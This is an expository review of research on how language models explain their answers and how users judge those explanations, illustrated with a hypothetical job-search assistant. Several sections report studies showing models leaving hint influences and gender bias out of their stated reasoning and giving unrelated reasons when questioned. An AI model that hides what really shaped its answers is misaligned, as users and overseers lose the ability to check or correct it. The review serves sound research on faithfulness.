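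In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people given no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. The contrastive version did better on perceived understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = .041), which could easily be a chance result of testing each scenario separately.

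A contrastive explanation also has to address the alternative the user has in mind. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, but people preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never considered tossing it.

This kind of question could reveal a lot on the job site. Larkfield Dental and Tarn Street Legal both offer daytime hours and use the receptionist's front-desk experience. If she asks why Larkfield came first, an honest contrastive answer would leave out those shared advantages and mention only the payment. The assistant can give that answer if the site allows it, because the rule is in its system prompt.

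### Explanations on request

In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) tested whether people do better when they choose to see an explanation. In their online experiment, 96 people used a data assistant that provided explanations either automatically or on request. They conclude that explanations on request reduced *extraneous cognitive load*, the mental effort caused by how information is presented rather than by the task itself. Lower load was associated with more trust and better performance.

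The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the assistant but could not assign them a level of mental effort, so only the first link in this chain, from version to effort, comes from a randomised comparison. Someone who works with data every day would probably find the assistant less tiring, score higher and trust it more, whichever version they used. Effort would then correlate with trust and performance even if it affected neither.

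The first link is uncertain too. *The Role of Automatic Versus User-Invoked Explanations in Enhancing User Trust* (Sirbu, 2024), a master's thesis, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 96 people and the same two versions, but reports no difference in cognitive effort between them. Extraneous load is narrower than overall effort, so both results could be right, but an effect that appears on only one of the two measures needs confirming. Both versions also offered explanations, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than none.

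Explanations can reduce mental effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with a program that suggests which settings to try next in a search for the best combination. They found the work less mentally demanding with explanations, with no reliable difference between the three explanation formats. Some of the reduction may be due to practice, since the comparison was with a baseline phase of the study. An explanation that makes a hard task easier may save more effort than it takes to read, but raw material may not, as with the data catalogue that lowered ratings in the study by Schelhorn and colleagues.

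A prompt writer can have the assistant always explain, explain on request, or decide when to explain. The third strategy appears in *Uncertainty-Triggered Intelligent Explanations in LLM-based Data Assistants*, a proposed topic for student theses at the University of Passau. For the job site, the instruction might be "Explain your order when two jobs fit almost equally well." The receptionist wouldn't have to think of the question, but the model would have to recognise when two jobs are that close.

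### When the result isn't what users expected

A surprising result may make people want an explanation. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on 227 single people in the United States. Participants used a fictitious dating site that claimed to use a matching algorithm; the study did not involve a language model. The site said that it normally generated five "Top Picks", and the researchers set the number each person received at two, five or ten. People received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none.

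The paper's abstract and Penn State's *To explain or not?*, an article from the university where some of the researchers work, give different accounts of the results:

| Matches delivered | Paper's abstract | Penn State's article |
|---|---|---|
| Five, as promised | A concise explanation was more effective | People trusted the site without an explanation |
| Two | A detailed explanation improved perceived understanding and trust | People needed a detailed explanation |
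| Ten | A detailed explanation improved perceived understanding and trust | A simple explanation increased trust |

Both accounts support a detailed explanation when the site falls short of expectations, and both suggest that people need little or none when it meets them. They differ on cases where the site does better than expected. The study had nine groups of about 25 people, so the measured differences between groups are probably imprecise. It is still relevant because it measured perceived understanding, which is close to perceived transparency, and few other experiments have varied both the explanation and whether the system met expectations.

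The dating site also announced the shortfall, so nobody could miss it. A job assistant can fail less visibly, for example by suggesting a job whose advertised hours are out of date. The receptionist would have no reason to be surprised, so an instruction to explain disappointing results would not help her.

Even when people notice a poor result, an explanation can make it more persuasive than it should be. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants using suitability scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. For three applicants, the scores were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how factors such as grades and English skills affected each score. The researchers wanted people to compare the charts with the CVs and discover the mistakes.

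People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), but their own ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores. The low scores surprised people, and that surprise largely accounted for their lower trust, but the charts seem to have made the scores more convincing. So if the job site finds only one vacancy, it should avoid reassuring the receptionist about how thoroughly it searched. It would be more useful to say "Only one job within five miles has no night shifts", because the receptionist can check that or decide to travel further.

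### An accurate explanation that confused people

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that helps shoppers choose a laptop. A language model writes the descriptions, but a separate program ranks the laptops by calculating penalties for features that don't match the request. The chatbot can therefore show exactly what determined the order, which most assistants can't do. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a radar chart and a written summary, and another click adds a table of the penalties.

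Several participants liked the idea. One called the ranking "clear", and another called the ranking system "really good". Yet the explanation caused the most severe of the seven usability problems the researchers identified. They rated the problem 3 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), and it affected four of the seven participants. The task built around the explanation also got the lowest ratings for ease, although satisfaction with the chatbot remained high.

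Most of the trouble came from the presentation. One participant asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" and would have preferred ordinary numbers. Another wanted "a positive experience" and found it backwards that higher numbers meant a worse result. The radar chart was hard to read with three laptops on it. The participant who asked about the price also had a problem that better wording alone wouldn't fix. The program had ranked a laptop lower because of its storage, based on a requirement it had inferred and the participant had never mentioned.

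Schott and colleagues recommend describing how well each laptop matches, replacing the radar chart, and letting users confirm or correct any requirements the chatbot has inferred. Their study can identify problems but not how common they are, and it did not compare the chatbot with a version without the explanation. The researchers also told participants to try the feature, so it is unclear how many would have opened it on their own. Three people opened the product comparison by mistake when they wanted the explanation, which is a risk with any explanation users have to find themselves.

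### Instructions for the job site

The job site could turn these findings into the following lines for its system prompt. Nobody has tested these lines, and most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

| Situation | Possible instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The request is specific and the site can meet it | "List the jobs, then offer to explain your choice." | People needed little explanation when the dating site kept its promise. The evidence that explanations on request save effort is mixed. |
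| The user asks why one job is above another | "Give only the reasons that separate the two jobs, including payment." | Winikoff's shorter, contrastive explanations earned more trust than full ones, though from rule-based systems. |
| The user asks about someone else's decision, such as a rejection letter | "Explain it in detail and suggest what to do next." | Wang and colleagues found the highest ratings when ChatGPT gave reasons for a doctor's diagnosis, but the illnesses differed between versions. |
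| There are fewer suitable jobs than promised | "Name the requirement that ruled out the others." | Both accounts of the dating study favour more detail here. Naming a requirement the user can check is a precaution suggested by Hunsicker's results. |
| The assistant has assumed a requirement | "Tell the user what you assumed and ask if it is right. Use everyday units, not scores." | An unrequested storage requirement and unexplained penalties confused people in the laptop study. |

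Zhang's results differed by experience and task, which suggests also instructing the assistant to ask a question first when the user hasn't decided what kind of work she wants.

The job site should disclose its rule about paying employers regardless of these conditions. The receptionist can't ask about a rule she doesn't know exists, and if both jobs look suitable, the result won't make her suspicious. Two of the seven laptop shoppers said a commercial chatbot might steer them towards more expensive products. The job site could make any such steering clear to its users by stating the rule above the chat, where they can see it before they ask for anything.

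## Checking whether an explanation reflects how the answer was produced

The job site's engineers wrote the rule about paying employers, so they can check whether the assistant's reasons mention it, but nobody writes down most of the other influences on an answer. When a prompt asks for reasons, the model produces them like any other text, by continuing with words that fit. A sentence about six years at a front desk fits a job recommendation because people who recommend jobs write such sentences. The sentence may also describe what led the model to recommend that job, but asking for reasons doesn't give the model a record of its own calculations.

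Users can't tell whether an explanation reflects how the answer was produced, because it reads the same either way. Similarly, in the headline study by Sharma and colleagues, people rated deliberately fake explanations about as highly as the others. To find out what influenced an answer, someone has to change the input and run the request again, as the engineers did in the warehouse test.

### The hint test

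The most common version of this check adds something to the input that shouldn't matter. It needs no users. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation or reasoning trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

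The faithfulness rate is the number of kept cases that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of kept cases.

In an example with invented counts, the job site's engineers take 200 old requests, each with four vacancies, and have the assistant choose one and explain why. They then repeat each request with the added line "A colleague of mine likes this one" about one of the three jobs the assistant didn't choose, picked at random. The choice stays the same in 140 cases, moves to the colleague's job in 50 and moves to one of the other two jobs in 10. The explanation mentions the colleague in 15 of the 50 cases, a rate of 30%.

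Some of those 50 changes may be due to chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Ten choices moved to the two jobs that nobody had recommended, about five for each, so about five would probably have moved to the colleague's job anyway. That leaves about 45 changes due to the hint, so the corrected rate is 15/45, or 33%. The other 30 or so explanations may be sensible and correct about the job, but they leave out something that changed the choice.

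A high rate would be only partly reassuring, because the test covers only the influence the engineers planted. For example, an assistant could mention every colleague and still never mention payment.

According to Young, this line of work began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers in the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them.

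Chen, Benton and colleagues then used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

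### Newer models

Both of those models are now old. The table compares their rates with measurements from 2026.

| Study | Model | Hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, March 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| | Lowest of 12 models (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| | Highest of 12 models (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
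| Luo and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.5% |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 12.0% |

The September figures come from Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. The studies used different hints and rules for what counts as acknowledgement, so the figures don't show that models have become less candid since March. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in Young's study as in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

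How often a model appears to acknowledge what influenced its answer depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 classified Qwen3.5-27B's traces as acknowledging 68.3% of the hints that had changed its answer. With keyword rules and a panel of three other models as the judge, the figure was 98.9%. The conclusion that unmentioned influences remain common is safer than any single percentage.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's study, they acknowledged it 79.4% of the time when it was a supposed leak of the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The second hint is closer to ordinary use, where a user's earlier messages can sway a later answer.

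All the 2026 rates are for models that anyone can download. The leading companies withhold the raw traces of their best assistants, so outsiders can test only the summaries and visible explanations. The test also works less well on strong models, because they seldom follow a misleading hint, which leaves few cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues make this objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They also quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

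Users who see only a model's answer learn even less about how it was produced than users who can also read its reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and visible answers separately for words that could refer to a misleading hint, such as "professor" and "grader". In the 10,506 cases where the answer matched the hint, such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93% of the traces and in none of the 819 answers. However, the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so some answers may have been too short to mention the hint. Keyword searches also miss mentions that use other words.

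A user who doubts an answer can ask about it afterwards, but this doesn't reliably reveal the cause either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that text in a reasoning trace can change an answer. They planted sentences in the traces of three open models, such as a reason to avoid Einstein when the request was for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Across 50 such requests, the expected name appeared in over 99% of the original lists but in only 7% to 44% after the planting, depending on the model and the sentence.

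Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned Einstein. When the planted reason was fairly sensible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name), the three models gave it in 14%, 35% and 71% of their replies. When it was a declaration of hatred for humans, they gave it in 1%, 5% and 18%. Otherwise they offered unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question even when Einstein was still on the list, which would make these rates somewhat too low.

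### Instructions and training to be candid

A prompt writer might try to fix this with a line such as "Mention everything that influenced your answer." Luo and colleagues tested a similar instruction, to cite exactly the factors that influenced the answer, on questions designed to bring out social bias. In one question, two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, are on a conference panel, and the model has to decide which of them knew her material.

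The researchers changed each fact in turn to see how much it affected the answer. They then calculated the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cited each fact as a reason for the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations most often cited the facts that affected the answer most.

| Model | No instruction | Told to cite the true factors | Uncredited facts removed |
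|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.819 |

The instruction raised the correlation by 0.04 at most, well within the margin of error. Telling the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, as Luo and colleagues did on the hint questions, had a worse side effect. Where the opinion still changed the answer, Qwen's explanations acknowledged it 1.9% of the time, down from 22.5%, and Gemma's never did. This may be because an explanation that relied on the opinion would have contradicted the instruction.

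Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but removing a step changed the answer about as rarely as before (15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1%). A test of one model on 100 film reviews is too limited to support their conclusion that prompting can't create faithfulness. A step can also be a true reason without being necessary. For example, a review that calls a film both slow and dull would still be negative if one of those words were removed.

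The last column of the table shows a method that changes the answer to fit the explanation. A second model identifies the facts the explanation cites and deletes the rest from the question, and the first model then answers again. If the explanation never mentions the wheelchair, the second answer can't depend on it. For Gemma, this worked much better than the instruction, but it barely helped the smaller Qwen model, which cited different facts each time it answered. The method also can't remove reasons that the explanation cites but that didn't affect the answer.

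Training can make explanations more faithful than an instruction can. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted phrase when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The gain carried over to new sets of questions but only poorly to different kinds of influence, for example from random phrases to a user's stated opinion, so a model trained to mention one influence may still omit another.

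In the same study, ordinary training on examples taught the models to predict quite accurately whether a phrase had changed their answer, but their explanations still didn't mention it. The omission is therefore not always due to a lack of information. A prompt writer can't retrain the model, though, and current evidence suggests that an instruction to be candid does little by itself.

### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

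How an answer was produced doesn't always matter. A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and the receptionist can phone Larkfield Dental to ask when it closes. If it closes at six, the job there meets her wish to stop working nights, even though the assistant ranked it first for another reason. On this view, an explanation is an argument for the answer, and users should judge it by whether its claims are true and sufficient to support that answer.

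The view holds when the user wants to know if the answer is right, can check the claims in the explanation, and would have enough reason to accept the answer if those claims were true. It is a good defence of worked arithmetic or a linked source. It is weaker when the explanation leaves out something important. For example, both jobs in the receptionist's case have daytime hours, so confirming the hours wouldn't tell her why one came first or whether a better job was further down the list.

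It fails when the question is about the decision itself. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over repeated trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.

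None of the explanations gave gender as a reason. One cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and one from the version with the genders swapped cited the older candidate's experience. An applicant who checked either explanation against the CVs would have found nothing wrong. The bias is visible only when someone swaps the genders and compares the results. An employer can run that test, but a rejected applicant can't.

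Mayne and colleagues found a similar case with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-3.5. In an imagined accident, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

Mayne and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations partly reflect how models produce their answers. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other models were given the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, about 35% of the largest possible rise (9.55 of 27.5 points). That share ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

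This is good evidence that explanations are often informative about a model's behaviour. However, much of the benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, it helped almost as much (31.7%, compared with 35.9%, for the GPT-5 family). Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

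The results for protected traits are mixed. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like the accident (6%, compared with 43% for diabetes cases). But in income predictions, changing the person's sex or race didn't make explanations any more likely to mislead. An employer checking a particular decision can't rely on either average and has to change the trait in that case and run it again.

### What people can tell from a trace

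Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people who read a model's reasoning trace can tell how it got from one point to the next. Their 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, read traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved easy school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, the researchers marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences as candidates. Participants had to pick the candidate whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. The researchers knew the right choice because they had removed each candidate and let the model continue.

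Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One problem concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," without which the model would have gone on to plan its next move instead. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question.

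Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take traces at face value. That is fair if a reader wants to know how the model produced the text, but the study tested what changed the next sentence, not what changed the final answer. "Let me break this down" can affect the wording that follows without affecting the total distance. Participants could presumably still have spotted a mistake in the sums. The study therefore gives much more reason to doubt a trace as an account of the model's process than as working that a reader can check.

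### Signals from inside the model

A company could show users measurements of the model's internal activity instead of asking the model about itself. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents a chat window that does this for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

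The measurements use *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write many replies that showed a trait and many that showed its opposite. Subtracting the average activations of the second set from those of the first gave a direction, v, for the trait. Just before each new reply, the software takes the current activations, a, and calculates how far they point in that direction:

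score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A circular chart shows the scores for all six traits, and a second panel shows how a chosen trait has changed since the start.

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations with the chatbot. Nobody saw a display in the first. In the second, 81 people again saw no display, 85 saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and 80 saw the version that updated after every message. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot's behavior on each trait. The main measure was the gap between these ratings and the average internal scores over the conversation.

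People who saw either display gave ratings closer to the internal scores than people who saw none (d = −0.36, p = .008). The updating display helped people judge the conversation as a whole better than the fixed one did (d = −0.32, p = .037), but there is no clear evidence that it helped them judge the chatbot's scores at the end. Over the study, people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour (p = .046) and trusted it more (p = .014), but they did not become more accurate. People with a display did not become more confident. The study didn't measure perceived transparency.

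The main problem is that the researchers graded participants against the same kind of score that the chart had shown them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine many readings into one judgement. Still, someone who trusted the chart would do well even if it were wrong. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout, but the participant may have judged the replies correctly.

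The researchers checked the scores beforehand by writing system prompts that called for different levels of each trait, and the scores followed those levels closely. This supports using the scores to track a trait that someone has deliberately increased or decreased, but it is weaker support for preferring them to a reader's judgement of an ordinary conversation.

A prompt writer can't add such a display with an instruction, because it requires access to the model's activations. The display would also show only the traits its designers had chosen. The receptionist couldn't learn from any of these six that Larkfield Dental had paid for its position. The engineers could confirm this by marking Tarn Street Legal as the paying employer and running her request again.

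## Checking whether users accept the right answers

To test whether an explanation helps users rely on the assistant appropriately, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept. Rerunning a request with a changed input can show what influenced the answer, but not whether the explanation helps users in this way.

### Counting what users accept

Three rates are useful here:

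- acceptance of correct answers = correct answers accepted ÷ correct answers shown
- acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
- false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

In an invented example, the job site's engineers show users 100 suggested jobs. Half meet all the user's requirements and half break one, for instance by including night work. A user decides correctly by accepting a suitable job or rejecting an unsuitable one.

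| Version | Suitable jobs accepted | Unsuitable jobs accepted | False trust | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25/55 = 45% | 55% |
| Reasons for the job | 35 of 50 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30/65 = 46% | 55% |
| Reasons for and against | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20/55 = 36% | 65% |

Users accept 55 of the suggested jobs when the assistant gives no reasons and 65 when it gives only reasons in favor of each job. Five of the ten extra jobs are suitable and five are unsuitable, so users make no more right decisions. When the assistant gives reasons for and against each job, users again accept 55, but more of those jobs are suitable, so an engineer who compared only total acceptance would pick the wrong version.

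False trust can also be misleading because it depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose 90 of the 100 jobs were suitable, and users who saw no reasons still accepted 60% of the suitable jobs and 50% of the unsuitable ones. They would accept 54 suitable jobs and 5 unsuitable ones, so false trust would drop from 45% to 8% (5/59) even though their judgement had not improved. Comparing the two acceptance rates is safer.

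### Hard science questions

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati used all three measures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed five groups of 25 high school graduates different versions of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a very difficult Indian entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

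One group saw only R1's answers. Another also saw its raw reasoning traces, and a third saw GPT-4o mini's summaries of those traces. For the other two groups, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote explanations after R1 had answered. For one group it argued that the answer was correct, and for the other it gave arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
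|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The last column comes closest to measuring perceived transparency. People found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though V3 wrote them without access to R1's reasoning and had to defend every answer, right or wrong. They found the traces least helpful, although R1 had produced those while working out its answer. The one-sided arguments also had the highest acceptance of wrong answers, so a prompt writer whoChose the version users found most transparent would have chosen that one.

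Palod and colleagues' figures for traces don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. People who saw a trace accepted 75.0% of correct answers, up from 60.4% without one, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed. If that difference is real, the traces improved people's judgement. The figures for one-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, but these explanations also raised acceptance of correct answers (by 13.6 points) more than acceptance of wrong ones (by 3.8).

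The researchers also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust was highest with no explanation, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and they report no significance tests.

The sample is too small to rank the five versions. In the most promising result, arguments for and against cut acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, or from 52 to 45 answers out of 96. (These figures imply that each of the two groups had 24 people, not 25.) If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about 7. The true interval is probably wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and some people accept answers more readily than others.

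By the same rough method, the traces' effect on correct answers has a p-value of about .03, which would no longer be significant after correcting for comparing four kinds of explanation with none. The 26.5-point gap in helpfulness between one-sided arguments and traces is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. But they judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Feeling that they understood may have led people to accept answers, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

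The prompt for two-sided explanations asked for up to 250 words on why the answer "might be correct" and up to 250 on why it "might be incorrect". In the paper's example, R1 answered a calculus problem correctly. V3's case against the answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. Such objections apply to almost any calculation and could discourage people from accepting correct answers. Asking for a specific objection might work better, but the study didn't test this.

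### Links and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. With help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time, and its replies came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

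| Theta's reply | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = .002).

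Participants also rated whether Theta's reply offered "good justification for its answer", which is close to perceived explainability. Without sources, explanations of correct answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Bare answers averaged 2.58 when correct and 2.81 when wrong. Explanations roughly doubled the ratings, but participants rated wrong answers about as highly as correct ones.

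Most people never opened a link (189 of the 308). When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Twenty-nine people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. A company could exploit this by adding links that don't support the answer.

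Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, readers can notice a mistake like the one about Brazil only if the explanation includes the figures.

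### Puzzles in pictures and in words

An explanation can also help people correct an AI's mistakes. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 students to solve visual puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes, and another 80 to answer verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The researchers measured *error recovery*, which means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. This is harder than rejection alone, since someone can replace one wrong answer with another.

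| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
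| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations of the visual puzzles substantially reduced error recovery. They reported a highly significant difference between the types of support (p < .001), but the test result was identical to the one for accuracy, so it was probably a mistake. The revised version has a more cautious title, and the difference in recovery is not significant (p = .055). With only 20 students per type of support, that result doesn't rule out harm, and the gap between recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5% is worth testing in a larger study.

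On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations helped students most, with the best results on every measure. Students who saw them also gave the highest ratings for understanding, with an average of 4.40 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the experts' explanations and 3.26 for the probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues think one reason may be that the LSAT questions and explanations are both verbal. A reader can compare each step with the question, but has to turn a verbal account of a pattern back into shapes. Other differences could also matter, such as the probabilities being less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities. A job recommendation is more like an LSAT question than a pattern question, as long as the user can see the advert.

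In a smaller study of the visual puzzles, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation. Their accuracy barely changed after the explanation (49.8% before, 48.8% after), but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 (p = .010). Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw either of two kinds of explanation were about as confident in their decisions as people who saw none, with all three group averages between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7.

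### Long explanations and confident wording

The instruction "explain in detail" may convince users without helping them judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the models to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers also varied the length of the explanations, either by asking for as few words as possible or by cutting each explanation down to the statement of certainty.

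Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty.

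The wording of the certainty statements strongly affected people's confidence, which is useful if the wording is accurate. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78), while people who read ordinary explanations did so less well (about 0.6). When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished right from wrong answers better.

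But the matched wording didn't make participants more accurate when they had to choose an answer themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. The receptionist is better placed because she can skip a doubtful job or phone the employer.

A prompt writer can't fully reproduce the matching with an instruction. The researchers read the probabilities from inside the model, while "say how sure you are" produces only the model's own estimate in words. Earlier research they cite found such estimates less accurate.

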